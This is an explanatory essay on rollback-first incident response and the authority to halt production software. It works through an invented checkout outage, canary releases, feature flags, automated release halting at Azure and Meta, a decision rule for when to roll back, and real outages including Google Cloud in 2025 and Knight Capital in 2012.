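# Rolling back first, and who has the authority to halt production systems

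## What do rollback-first response and authority to halt mean?

Rollback-first response means that when a system people depend on begins to fail after a change, engineers return it to the last version that worked before they look for the cause. The practice is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large software services running, which began at Google more than two decades ago. Authority to halt concerns who may order the rollback or stop the system altogether, and whether that person can do so at any hour without asking anyone.

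### An invented outage

Suppose an online shop has a checkout program that handles about 1,000 payment attempts an hour. The program is a production system, meaning software that real customers are using, not a test copy. The shop's managers require 99.9 per cent of payment attempts to succeed over 30 days. A numerical reliability target like this is called a service-level objective (SLO). The shop gets about 720,000 attempts in 30 days, so the target allows about 720 failures. Engineers call that allowance the error budget.

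On a Tuesday at 14:00, the checkout team finishes releasing a new version, which combines a redesigned gift-card form with a dozen smaller changes. The team had first released it to a small share of traffic (a canary release), but in a country where the shop sells no gift cards. Now one payment in five fails. At 14:06 an automatic alert reaches the on-call engineer, who is on duty to respond to incidents. It shows that customers' payments are failing, but not why. In Google's *Incident Management Guide*, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues recommend this kind of alert because measurements of a system's inner workings are a poor guide to what users experience.

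The shop has an incident, an unplanned fault in a production system that needs an immediate response. In a bigger incident, an incident commander would direct the response, whatever that person's ordinary rank. Here the on-call engineer works alone. She opens a graph of failed payments, sees that failures climbed as the new version spread, and at 14:12 starts a rollback, which returns the checkout to its earlier version. By 14:20 payments go through again, though nobody knows what caused the failures. At 200 failures an hour, about 67 payments failed in the twenty minutes. Her rollback is a mitigation, an action that reduces the harm of an incident whether or not anyone knows its cause.

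The developers diagnose the failure after the rollback, when no customers are waiting. On Wednesday they reproduce it on a test copy and find that the new form drops the last digit of older gift card numbers. They fix the form, add a test and release it again on Thursday. They also write a postmortem, an account of how the incident unfolded. Crume and colleagues want postmortems to be blameless, which means looking for weaknesses in systems, procedures and training without blaming individuals.

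The team could have fixed forward, which means repairing the fault by releasing new code instead of returning to the old version. If finding the dropped digit had taken two hours, and writing, testing and releasing the repair another hour, the broken form would have stayed live until about 17:06. About 620 payments would have failed, using up most of the month's error budget.

Real shops fail in much the same way. On 5 March 2026, Amazon's store had checkout failures and fluctuating prices for hours, which a spokesperson attributed to "a software code deployment" (CNA, *Amazon says it fixed issue that led to website outage for thousands*, 2026). In *Failures and Fixes*, Sillito and Kutomi (2020) examined thirty incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from published reports, and traced ten to the deployment of new code or a new configuration. Their sample leans towards memorable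 failures, so one in three isn't an estimate for the industry, but it does make it sensible to check for a recent release first.

### The norm as Google published it

The best-known statement of the norm is *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017), a blog post by a Google engineer that summed up the company's philosophy as "rollbacks are normal". When a team finds or reasonably suspects an error in its new release, it rolls back before investigating. Nobody takes a rollback request as an attack on the team or the person who wrote the faulty code.

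Reasonable suspicion is a low threshold. The engineer at the shop knew only that the problem coincided with the release. A failure at the shop's card payment processor could have been the cause instead, in which case her rollback would have fixed nothing, but she would have lost only a few minutes and ruled out the release. According to Hilton, no one at Google will ask why an engineer rolled back a change, as long as the accompanying note describes the problem the engineer saw. Requiring engineers to name the faulty line of code would force them to diagnose the problem before acting, which would defeat the purpose of rolling back first.

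Hilton argues against fixing forward largely because people make mistakes under pressure. A developer who codes a repair while managers hover and users see errors will almost inevitably get something wrong in the code, the testing or the deployment. Google had often seen a hasty fix fail or make things worse. Even a fix that works takes the system further from a state that engineers know to be good, to a version that has skipped the usual tests. Hilton's argument depends on rollbacks being easy and low-risk, which a team has to arrange beforehand. Hilton advises a team that has not rolled back for a few weeks to do so for practice. Google still links to the post from its *Site Reliability Engineering* page, a companion to the new second edition of its handbook.

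Other descriptions of incident response put diagnosis before mitigation. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models analyse cloud failures, describes a standard lifecycle of detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation, in which engineers choose the mitigation based on the root cause they have identified. This may be the only possible order when no recent change explains the fault. But if engineers always follow it, users remain exposed to the fault for as long as the diagnosis takes.

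### Why mitigation comes before diagnosis

Harm builds up from the moment a fault reaches users until a mitigation takes effect. Diagnosis lengthens that interval only if the mitigation has to wait for it. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, therefore proposes that teams measure their success by the time to mitigate an outage rather than the time to fix it. Mace argues that the time needed to understand a problem is very hard to shorten, since engineers who could find problems easily would mostly not have caused them. It is easier to build tools that work before anyone understands the problem.

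Mace calls such a tool a generic mitigation, meaning it is useful against a wide variety of outages. Its most important property is that "you don't need to fully understand your outage to use it." Rollback is the most common example. It would have fixed the shop's checkout just as well if the new form had exhausted the servers' memory or sent payments to the wrong address. Other examples are moving traffic from a failing site to a healthy one, adding machines, and blocking a single user whose requests crash the system.

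The word "fully" matters in that sentence because the engineer still has to recognise the kind of failure, though not its mechanism. Mace describes an engineer who moves traffic away from a server where a recent release has caused errors, then sees the same errors half an hour later when the next server receives that release. At the shop, the graph of failures against the spread of the new version showed the kind of failure in six minutes.

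*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's handbook, advises engineers facing a major outage to ignore the instinct to search for the root cause and instead make the system work as well as it can under the circumstances. It compares them to novice pilots, who learn that their first duty in an emergency is to fly the airplane. New engineers, especially those from product development, often find it unsettling to restore service before finding the cause. A fair objection is that a quick mitigation can destroy evidence, because a restored system no longer shows its fault. Google's answer is to save logs and similar traces along the way.

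A mitigation can also do damage. During a fifteen-minute worldwide YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky procedure for shedding load, and it set off a chain of further failures. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, concludes from this that the risk of a mitigation should be in proportion to the severity of the outage.

### Four ways to stop the harm

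A rollback restores everything in the release to its earlier state, so the shop lost a dozen harmless changes along with the faulty form. The loss grows with the number of changes since the last good version. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues expect AI tools to multiply the amount of new code at Google, and they warn that a rollback past dozens of rapid changes can remove bug fixes and security patches. Restoring the old code also doesn't undo what the new code did while it was running. Engineers ended three of the seven deployment failures in Sillito and Kutomi's interviews by rollback, and in two of those three they also had to clean up logs or clear stored data.

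Turning off one feature removes less than a rollback does. A feature flag is a setting that turns a piece of behaviour on or off without a new release. With one, the shop's engineer could have disabled the gift-card form and left the other changes in place. But she would have needed to know that gift cards were causing the problem, and someone would have had to build the flag in advance.

Google used such a switch to respond to its outage of 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier the company had added a new check on customers' usage quotas to the system that screens requests to its cloud services. A policy change then triggered a fault in the new code, and the system crashed around the world. The check had no feature flag, but it did have a "red button", Google's name for a kill switch, a control built to stop a feature or a whole system at once. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, had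 the button ready after about 25 and finished applying it within 40, according to the incident report quoted in TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. On its status page Google (2025) reported that bypassing the check let most regions recover within two hours. One large region took longer because restarting programs all sent requests to a database there at once and overloaded it. Hochstein (2025) observes in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* that a recovering system works in a different mode from a healthy one and that engineers can seldom test that mode. In this case engineers diagnosed the fault before they mitigated it. The faulty code was already two weeks old, so the latest release was not the obvious suspect.

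A fallback is a simpler behaviour that a system uses when its main component is off. If the fault had been in the part of the shop that picks products for each visitor, the engineer could have shown everyone the same list of best-sellers. Pages would still load and people would still buy, though probably somewhat less. Walcer and colleagues report that Google builds such reduced modes on purpose and that users may not even notice them. Service is poorer while a fallback runs, and the team has to maintain it even when it isn't running. Mace says that trying to invent one during an outage "will always bite you", so the team has to build it beforehand.

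Halting the whole system costs the most, because a closed shop turns away the four customers in five whose payments would have succeeded. It is still the right choice when every further minute does irreparable damage. In an example from Google's troubleshooting chapter, a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, and freezing the system can be better than letting it run. If the new form had been overwriting the records of past orders, the engineer should have closed the checkout at once and accepted the lost sales.

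### The parts of authority

The on-call engineer could act at 14:12 without telephoning anyone because the shop's written rules gave her the right to order a rollback, her account had permission to carry it out, and the tool worked. A graph of failures alongside the release gave her the information she needed to decide, and she could expect that no manager would reverse her decision or hold it against her. The written right alone is formal authority. Practical authority, the ability to halt a system without asking anyone and without being overruled or penalised, also requires access, information and protection.

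Research on human oversight of AI systems supports a similar division. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only with causal power (the ability to make a difference to it), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Technical access and information correspond to the first two. Protection relates to both causal power and intentions. Overseers lack causal power if the stop button does not work or if their workplace disregards their actions by default. Fear of the consequences affects their intentions, since people who must file a report after overriding a system may hold back when they expect to have no good explanation. Sterz and colleagues consider this effect plausible but did not measure it. None of the four parts of authority corresponds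 to self-control, although an engineer who has just been woken by an alert may have less of it.

Visser, a site reliability engineer, has described what happened without such protection at a well-known website whose engineers always fixed forward. Visser was in charge of the weekly release when errors rose, and traced them to a few lines of code with no obvious fix. The developers who wrote them were asleep nine time zones away, so Visser rolled the site back, for the first time in its ten years or so. Colleagues were outraged that their work would now wait a week and miss its deadlines, and the dispute reached vice presidents. A sister team offered to make an extra release to limit the supposed disaster. Rollback became the site's default only later. This is one participant's recollection, but it shows an engineer who had the access and information to act, and no assurance about what would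 follow. A norm that covered only the order of the technical steps would not have helped, so it matters that Hilton's version includes a rule about blame.

The invented shop is an easy case for both the norm and the engineer because failed payments are easy to count, the old version is known to work, and restoring it brings the money back. A ranking model, which uses machine learning to decide which items, posts or advertisements a user sees and in what order, may do harm without producing any error messages, and switching it off may immediately cost the firm income. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise similar doubts. Does the norm apply to models on which a firm's revenue depends? If it does, can the engineer on duty invoke it, or only someone senior enough to answer for the lost income?

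## How is ordinary software made easy to reverse?

The on-call engineer at the invented shop restored payments eight minutes after she started the rollback. She could do this because the old version was still available, the release tool could reinstall it, and the shop's database still worked with it. A team has to arrange all of this before the release. The same preparation determines how many customers a faulty version reaches before anyone notices.

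### Canary releases

A large service runs many identical copies of a program, called instances, and a load balancer distributes incoming requests among them. To release a new version, engineers restart the instances one group after another, so both versions serve customers for a while. In a canary release, engineers update a small group first and leave it running for a set time, known as the bake time. They then compare its error rate and latency (how long it takes to answer) with those of instances still on the old version. If the new version does no worse, they update a larger group; otherwise, they put the old version back.

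Engineers have to track the figures for each version separately. Suppose the old version fails 0.1 per cent of requests, the new one fails 2 per cent, and 1 per cent of the traffic goes to the new one. The whole service then fails about 0.12 per cent of requests, a rise too small to spot on a graph, even though the new version fails twenty times as often as the old. Hilton gives the example of a bug that affects only users with an apostrophe in their names. Such a bug may not show in the overall figures until most instances run the new version.

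Meta automates these steps with a tool that Grubic, Wang and colleagues describe in *Conveyor* (2023). A common plan updates 1 per cent of a service's instances, then 10 per cent, then all of them, on the assumption that a bug will probably show early. After each phase, the tool runs health checks defined by the service's owners. A check may use a fixed limit, such as processor use above 90 per cent, or compare the updated instances with their own state before the release. It may also compare them with instances still running the old version, which guards against false alarms because a busy evening, for example, affects both versions. If a check fails, Conveyor by default restores the old version without waiting for a person.

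A small canary exposes fewer customers but produces evidence slowly. One per cent of the shop's traffic is ten payments an hour, so even a version that fails one payment in five would produce only about two failures an hour. Meta's largest service, which runs the code behind its web pages on more than half a million machines, has enough traffic for Conveyor to compare three-minute averages. Its new versions go to Meta's own employees first, then to 2 per cent of public traffic, then to everyone else. A background program that runs on every Meta machine has a 43-phase release plan that can take more than a week. Errors and slow answers are easy to measure, but detecting a fall in the quality of a ranking takes far more data.

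A release is fastest to reverse when the old version is still running. In a blue-green deployment, a team starts the new version on separate machines and moves the traffic to it, so the team can reverse the release just by moving the traffic back. This requires a second set of machines. A simple version of this scheme would need another 500,000 machines for Meta's largest service, so Meta updates its instances in place and reinstalls the old version if a check fails.

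### Feature flags

A feature flag separates installing code from using it. In the shop's program, the flag would be a condition in the checkout code that shows the new gift-card form if a setting is on and the old form otherwise. Both forms are on every server, and the team can turn the setting on for its own staff, then for one region, then for everyone, which amounts to a canary release of a single feature.

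The setting has to reach every server quickly. At Meta, a colleague reviews an engineer's change to a setting before it enters a central repository. A configuration system then sends the change to all running programs that subscribe to it, and they change their behaviour without restarting. According to *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure*, a February 2025 overview in *Communications of the ACM*, the system makes more than 100,000 live changes a day, each of which can reach millions of programs within seconds.

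This speed helps when something must be turned off in an emergency, but it also spreads a wrong setting everywhere before anyone can react. Google once changed a caching setting for YouTube worldwide because its engineers were fairly sure the change was harmless. The change disabled the service for 13 minutes, and Walcer and colleagues conclude that every change needs a canary, including changes to settings. Meta has since made automatic canary tests mandatory for all configuration changes.

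Flags become more hazardous as they age and accumulate. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations of settings, far more than a team will test. Once the new gift-card form has served everyone for a year, the old form is still in the program, but nobody has run it since and the rest of the shop has changed. Turning the flag off would send customers into code that may no longer work. Somebody may also turn a flag off by accident. On 19 May 2025, a configuration change mistakenly disabled a feature flag in Google Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines. The resulting problems lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes, and customers in two regions had trouble creating machines (Google Cloud, 2025). The usual remedy is to delete a flag and its unused code once the feature has settled. The team then has no switch for that feature and depends on rollback again.

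### Automatic halts and rollbacks

The shop had one release to suspect, but Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, had more than 300 a day when *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) described the system of that name that monitors them. About 45 per cent of Azure's clusters, or groups of machines, received several releases on the same day, and hardware and network faults occurred all the time for unrelated reasons. Release managers used to work out whether a release had caused a fault through emails and approvals from several teams. The system now calculates which release, if any, best accounts for the fault.

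The anomaly detector sorts error messages by type of fault, then uses data from the previous 30 days to forecast how often each type should occur. It treats a count more than four standard deviations from the forecast as an anomaly.

The next step compares the time of each fault with the times at which components arrived on the same machine. A fault counts as a vote to blame every component that arrived before it. It counts as a veto for any component that arrived after it, since a fault that was already occurring probably has another cause. Gandalf adds up the votes across all machines in four time windows: faults within 1 hour of a component's arrival, within 24 hours, within 72 hours, and over the whole period since. If Pᵢ is the number of votes in window i and B the number of vetoes, the component's score is

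S = Σ wᵢ · log((Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1))

where the sum covers only windows with more votes than vetoes. The weights w₁ to w₄ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so recent arrivals score higher. Suppose that 30 faults occur within an hour of one component's arrival and two days after another's, and that each component has two vetoes. All four windows count for the newer component, with a total weight of 15. Only the two longest count for the older one, with a total weight of 3, so its score is a fifth as high.

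Timing alone is a poor guide when many releases overlap, so Gandalf also uses location. It calculates what share of the machines with the fault had received the component in the relevant period, and rules out the component if the share is below 80 per cent. If only 50 of 100 machines with the fault had the new component, for example, something else is probably responsible. This test raised the system's precision by 77 per cent. Gandalf then picks the remaining component with the highest score, gradually giving less weight to older releases.

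Finally, a statistical classifier trained on past cases determines whether enough machines, clusters and customers are affected to justify a halt. If so, Gandalf sends a "no-go" signal to the deployment tool, which stops the release, and opens a ticket with the evidence for the responsible team. A quick analysis of the hour before and after each installation takes about five minutes. A slower one takes about three hours and covers 30 days to help catch faults that develop late. In one case, machines began crashing a day after a network update because a new driver conflicted with old firmware, and Gandalf traced the crashes to that update.

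Correlation can still point to the wrong release. A faulty update once deleted a folder without any immediate effect. When a later update to another component tried to use the folder, Gandalf identified the later update as the faulty one.

Li and colleagues measured Gandalf's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, and its recall, the share of real faults that it caught. Over eight months in 2018, it caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on the machines hosting customers' work, with a precision of 92.4 per cent. They put its recall at 100 per cent because no bad release caused a high-impact outage, which is a looser standard than catching every fault. Gandalf stopped 99.2 per cent of the suspicious releases before they left the test and pilot stages.

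Gandalf assessed more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage the cloud itself. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, for a precision of 94.9 per cent. It missed two real faults, which is a good record across so many deployments. Li and colleagues report a recall of 99.8 per cent, but by the usual definition, catching 37 faults and missing two gives about 95 per cent. Their figure appears to be the share of approved deployments that were sound.

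People could overrule Gandalf, and at least once they were wrong to do so. One team insisted that certain failures were unrelated to its update, and the release manager bypassed the "no-go". Gandalf halted the same update again at the next stage. The team then investigated properly and found that its update had caused the failures. Many Azure teams have since required Gandalf's approval before a release can enter the next region.

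Gandalf can automatically stop a release from spreading, but machines that already have the new version keep it until an engineer rolls them back. Conveyor restores the old version automatically. An AI agent responding to an incident might have to choose among many mitigations, but neither of these systems does.

### How much runs without approval

Most releases at Meta now go ahead without human approval. Grubic and colleagues examined more than 30,000 deployment pipelines, the automated sequences that build, test and install software, over three weeks in 2023. Of the pipelines for services that run in containers (isolated packages of software), 97 per cent worked without manual intervention. About 55 per cent released every code change as soon as it passed its tests, and 42 per cent released on a fixed schedule, mostly daily or weekly. In early 2018, only 12 per cent of services were fully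 automated. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* still reported 97 per cent in 2025.

Engineers who automate releases on this scale expect some to be bad. About 5.4 per cent of Meta's deployments failed, most of them in early phases where they did little or no harm. Of the deployments that finished, developers later reverted or patched 0.92 per cent by hand. This figure is the best guide to how many bad releases the automatic checks missed, though it excludes faults that nobody noticed or thought worth repairing.

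Full automation was less common among Meta's largest services, which together use 80 per cent of its computing capacity. Of their pipelines, 71.8 per cent were fully automated, and most of the rest waited for a person to confirm the last, large-scale stage. One main reason was that these services have complicated health checks, for which no threshold kept both false alarms and missed faults low. Human approval has therefore lasted longest where mistakes would affect the most people and are hardest to detect automatically. Some teams with fully automated pipelines prefer to release in the morning, so that engineers don't have to repair a failure at night.

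Frequent releases make each rollback easier. Meta went from releasing its website code three times a day to ten after switching to continuous releases, according to @Scale's *Scaling Releases*.

### Rehearsing a rollback

A rollback is itself a change to a production system, and it can fail. The old version may not be able to read data that the new one has written, or the tool that reinstalls it may have broken since anyone last used it. Hilton's practice rollbacks are meant to uncover these problems while the new release is working well.

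To test a rollback, the team puts the old version back, checks its logs and monitoring, and then reinstalls the new version. If the old version fails, the team returns to the new one straight away to end the disruption, then focuses on finding out why the rollback broke. Customers may see a brief fault, but if the team first discovered the problem in a real emergency, it would have two versions that don't work.

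Rehearsal also tests the people who would carry out the rollback. Walcer and colleagues want teams to confirm that a recovery procedure does what they need and that they know how to perform it. An engineer who has practiced a rollback is less likely to hesitate over the commands during a late-night incident.

### Changing a database in stages

Reinstalling old code doesn't undo changes to the database. Suppose the shop's new form needs an extra column in the payments table. If the team installs the new version, adds the column and then finds a bug, the old version will have to run with a table layout, or schema, that nobody has tested it with. Removing the column under pressure would risk losing the data in it.

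Hilton's solution is to spread the change over two releases. If the current version is v, the team first releases v+1, which does exactly what v does but can also handle the extra column. Once v+1 is running everywhere, the team adds the column and then releases v+2, which contains the new form. If the form has a bug, the engineer can roll back to v+1 without changing the database, because v+1 works with the column whether or not anything uses it.

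Releasing v+1 before changing the schema protects the team only if v+1 runs long enough in between to show that it is reliable. If the team found a fault in v+1 after the schema change, it could only roll back to v, which might not handle the new column. A safe rollback therefore requires an extra release with no visible benefit, which delays the feature.

Removing something from a database calls for similar patience. In March 2022 Google deleted a field from a payments database after removing every use of it from the code. But one part of the payments system received new releases slowly, and its live version still used the field. Customers couldn't complete purchases, and the makers of the game Pokémon GO had to postpone an event. A cautious team would wait until the field isn't needed by any running version or any version it might roll back to.

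Moving to a different database needs another precaution. Grubic and colleagues describe a common method in which the service writes new data to both databases but reads only from the old one, while a background process copies the older records across. If something goes wrong, the team deletes the new database and reinstalls the old code without losing any data.

Services that depend on one another have the same problem, since any of their owners may roll back at any time. Hilton suggests assuming that any service could roll back one version. A team that needs a feature introduced in version r+1 of another service would then wait until that service reaches r+2, so that a single rollback can't remove the feature.

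### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

The new quota check that brought down Google's cloud services in June 2025 had gone through a staged release on 29 May. The check was part of Service Control, a program that runs separately in each region. According to Google's full incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the staged release revealed no problem because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy change occurred, and none occurred during the release. The invented shop had the same problem when it tested a gift-card form in a country without gift cards.

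At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update inserted a policy with blank fields. The new code had spread region by region, but policy data went to every region within seconds. In each region the code tried to use a missing value, had no way to handle the error, and crashed. When the program restarted, it read the same blank fields and crashed again.

Google concluded that a feature flag would have prevented the outage. The flag would have turned on the new check gradually, starting with Google's internal projects, and the fault would have appeared in staging. But if a policy with blank fields had first arrived after the flag was on everywhere, the same crash would have followed.

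The "red button" that ended the crashes could turn the new check off but could not turn it on gradually. Hochstein found this puzzling, because in Hochstein's experience such buttons are an extension of a flag system. A red button can be much cruder than Google's. Walcer and colleagues mention an engineer who prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it. They advise engineers to decide what their button will be before making a risky change.

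Engineers had finished switching off the check within 40 minutes, but it took until 12:48, well over an hour later, for every region but one to recover, according to Google's preliminary report.

The exception was us-central1, the large region where the rush of restarting programs overloaded a database. It took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully. Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, which can prevent such overloads. With backoff, a program waits before retrying a failed request, roughly doubles the wait after each further failure, and adds a random amount so that thousands of instances don't all retry together. Without it, engineers had to slow the restarts by hand and send some of the traffic to databases that serve several regions.

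Service can also take a long time to recover after an ordinary rollback. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change overloaded the safety filter that serves Google's Gemini models. An automatic alert reached engineers after 17 minutes, and they rolled the change back and added capacity. Full recovery took 1 hour and 58 minutes from the start of the trouble because the old configuration had to spread and the servers had to recover (Google Cloud, 2026).

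After the June outage, Google froze all changes to Service Control. It promised to put every change to its critical programs behind a flag that is off by default, to roll out global data in steps, and to check that its systems use backoff. It also promised to make Service Control "fail open", meaning that if one of its checks breaks, requests go through without it. Failing open does little harm for a quota check, since the worst likely result is that some customers exceed their limits for an hour. It would be a bad choice for the check that decides whether a request is authorised, because letting everything through could do more harm than an outage.

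## When is rolling back first the right choice?

Even when a rollback is easy, an engineer has to decide whether to do it before knowing what caused the problem. Rolling back first takes several minutes and gives up the new version's improvements, and the release may turn out not to be at fault. Diagnosing first leaves customers exposed to the problem for longer. A short calculation can illustrate how the two options compare, although it heavily simplifies real incidents.

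### A simple decision rule

Let h be the harm the fault does per minute, and c the harm per minute of running the old version, which lacks the new one's improvements. Both must be in the same unit, such as lost payments. Let p be the probability that the latest change caused the fault, r the minutes a rollback takes, and D the minutes needed to diagnose and repair the fault.

If engineers diagnose first, the fault lasts D minutes and the loss is hD. If they roll back first and start investigating only afterwards, they lose hr during the rollback. The old version then runs for the D minutes of investigation and repair, which costs cD. There is also a probability of 1 − p that the rollback doesn't help and the fault continues for those D minutes, which adds (1 − p)hD to the expected loss. Rolling back first therefore loses less when

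hr + cD + (1 − p)hD < hD

Subtracting (1 − p)hD from both sides leaves hr + cD < phD, and dividing by hD gives

p > c/h + r/D

Suppose a rollback takes 10 minutes, diagnosis and repair take 120, and the old version does a twentieth as much harm per minute as the fault. The threshold is then 0.05 + 0.083, or about 0.13. An engineer should therefore roll back even if she thinks there is only a one-in-seven chance that the release caused the fault.

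The threshold is low because an unnecessary rollback does far less harm than an unnecessary wait. At the invented shop, where 200 payments an hour were failing, diagnosing first would lose 400 payments on these figures. A rollback that works would lose about 53 (33 while it runs and the equivalent of 20 from two hours on the old version), which is 347 fewer. A rollback that doesn't work would lose about 453, which is 53 more than diagnosing first.

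Other figures can push the threshold much higher:

| Situation | r (minutes) | D (minutes) | c/h | Roll back first if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 120 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Slow rollback | 60 | 120 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Quick repair | 10 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Costly old version | 10 | 120 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

On 14 March 2023, an upgrade to the software that manages Reddit's servers went wrong. Engineers had to choose between attempting a repair on the spot and rolling back through a lengthy restore, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages*. The site was down for 314 minutes.

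D is hard to estimate during an incident, and the right figure is the average, which may be well above the typical value. If nine repairs in ten take 30 minutes and the tenth takes 930, the average is 120 minutes. An engineer who counts on 30 minutes would set the threshold at 0.38 and often wait when she should roll back.

The rule also assumes that nobody investigates during the rollback. If a colleague does, the rollback does not delay the investigation and the r/D term disappears. Rolling back first is then better whenever p exceeds c/h, which is 0.05 in the original example.

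The most serious omission is harm done by the rollback itself. If that harm averages K, the threshold rises by K/(hD). A one-in-ten chance of causing a second outage as bad as the first would raise the threshold from 0.13 to 0.23. The rule also treats the harm as constant, although a fault may spread or destroy data permanently, and it assumes that a successful rollback ends all the harm. It leaves out other options, such as switching off one feature, and the value of learning from a rollback whether the release is at fault.

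### How often rollback ends an incident

Engineers can't measure p during an outage, but past outages give them a starting point. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* sorts thousands of the company's postmortems from 2010 to 2017 by what triggered the outage. New program versions triggered 37 per cent, configuration changes 31 per cent and hardware 2 per cent. The first two add up to 68 per cent, about five times the threshold in the example. But that total covers all releases and configuration changes, and on a day with thirty of them the latest may be an unlikely cause. The engineer at the shop had better evidence, because failures rose as the new version spread.

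*How to Fight Production Incidents* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examines severe incidents at Microsoft Teams, a chat and video-meeting service, and their postmortems. Satarin (2023), in a talk of the same title, breaks down how 152 incidents ended. Engineers ended 22.4 per cent of them by rollback, more than by any other method. They ended 21.1 per cent by changing infrastructure (such as adding capacity), 13.2 per cent by correcting configurations and 7.9 per cent with new code.

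A rollback can help only if a recent change caused the incident, which limits the share of incidents it can resolve. Wang, Bansal and colleagues report in *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* that about 60 per cent of the Teams incidents had causes other than bugs in code or configuration, such as failures in infrastructure or in services that Teams depends on. When a faulty configuration was the cause, engineers rolled back in 47 per cent of cases and corrected the configuration in 21 per cent. In cloud services that run generative AI, rollbacks made up 15.2 per cent of mitigations, according to *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025).

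Repairing code or configuration by hand took the Teams engineers significantly longer than rolling back. Some of that gap probably comes from differences between the incidents, since engineers are more likely to roll back when an obvious recent change is to blame. In about 30 per cent of incidents, poor documentation, weak procedures or manual deployment steps delayed mitigation even after engineers had identified the cause. An estimate of D that covers only the diagnosis will therefore be too low.

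These figures don't support the strongest claims for rollback. In *Keep incidents boring*, a software engineer writes that 99 per cent of incidents end through waiting or rolling back a recent change. In the Teams sample, 30 per cent of the incidents ended through a rollback or cleared up by themselves. The total rises to 46 per cent if it includes repairs by outside parties, which the Teams engineers presumably had to wait for. The sample contains only severe incidents with complete postmortems, so the share may be higher among minor faults.

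Among the thirty incidents that Sillito and Kutomi examined, rollback helped end five and a newly deployed fix helped end seven. In one of the seven, a configuration change had set a time limit too high, which combined with an older bug to make a service gradually run out of memory. The responders saw that the timing of the change very closely matched the start of the trouble, but they couldn't see how it could affect memory, so they left it in place and spent several hours on memory analysis. Afterwards they wished they had rolled it back, which would have ended the outage and shown them where to look. In the rule's terms, they had good evidence for a high p but discounted it because they knew of no mechanism. Under Hilton's standard of reasonable suspicion, they would have acted on the timing alone.

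GitLab, which makes a platform for storing and releasing code, tried to shorten its incidents by making rollback possible. GitLab's *FY22 Q1 Delivery OKR* (2021) set a target of cutting the average time to mitigate incidents caused by software changes from 5.6 hours to 3.8. Until then, engineers ended such incidents by merging a fix or a reversal of the faulty change and sending it through the whole release process. That took about six hours, including a canary release and its bake time. They could skip the process by applying a "hot patch", but this carried significant risk.

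By the end of April, the team had practised rollbacks every week on a test system and completed a dry run in production. It had not performed a real production rollback, so it had no evidence of how much time rollback saves, and the target shows only what GitLab expected to gain. The quarter's one hot patch fixed a bug that engineers had merged several days before anyone detected it, too long ago for a rollback to be suitable.

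### When reversing a change makes things worse

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. Its engineers made the problem worse by rolling back a new release. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

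The fault was in a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Two years later, programmers moved the code that counted completed trades, so Power Peg could no longer stop when it had filled an order. In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked that it was on all of them.

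When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent out orders without limit. While the system kept trading, engineers searched for the cause and uninstalled the new code from the seven working servers. This restored Power Peg on those servers, and because incoming orders still carried the flag, they began to fail in the same way. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Losses averaged roughly $10 million a minute, though the SEC's order does not separate out the losses after the uninstallation.

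The engineers had good reason to suspect the release, so the rule would have favoured a rollback. But the old code was safe only if no order carried the flag. They restored it without stopping the flagged orders, a combination Knight had never run on purpose. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the losses from growing, whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

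Sillito and Kutomi describe a milder case of the same problem. Responders rolled back a faulty configuration, which left the system with a set of configurations that nobody had tested together. The configurations were incompatible, and the system failed again.

Amazon tests for such combinations before a release. According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the most common obstacle to a rollback is a change in how programs store or exchange data. For example, servers may send each other a signal every five seconds and close the connection after a longer silence. If a new version sends the signal every ten seconds, servers on the old version will disconnect healthy servers on the new one whenever both are running, during a release or a rollback. Amazon's engineers therefore install a new version on half of a test system, then on all of it, and then roll it back in the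 same steps under simulated traffic. A test like this would probably have exposed Power Peg if it had included flagged orders.

A kill switch can also fail if engineers use it in an unfamiliar way. Cloudflare, whose network passes traffic between websites and their visitors, had an outage on 5 December 2025 that affected customers accounting for about 28 per cent of its web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) said it had been gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch.

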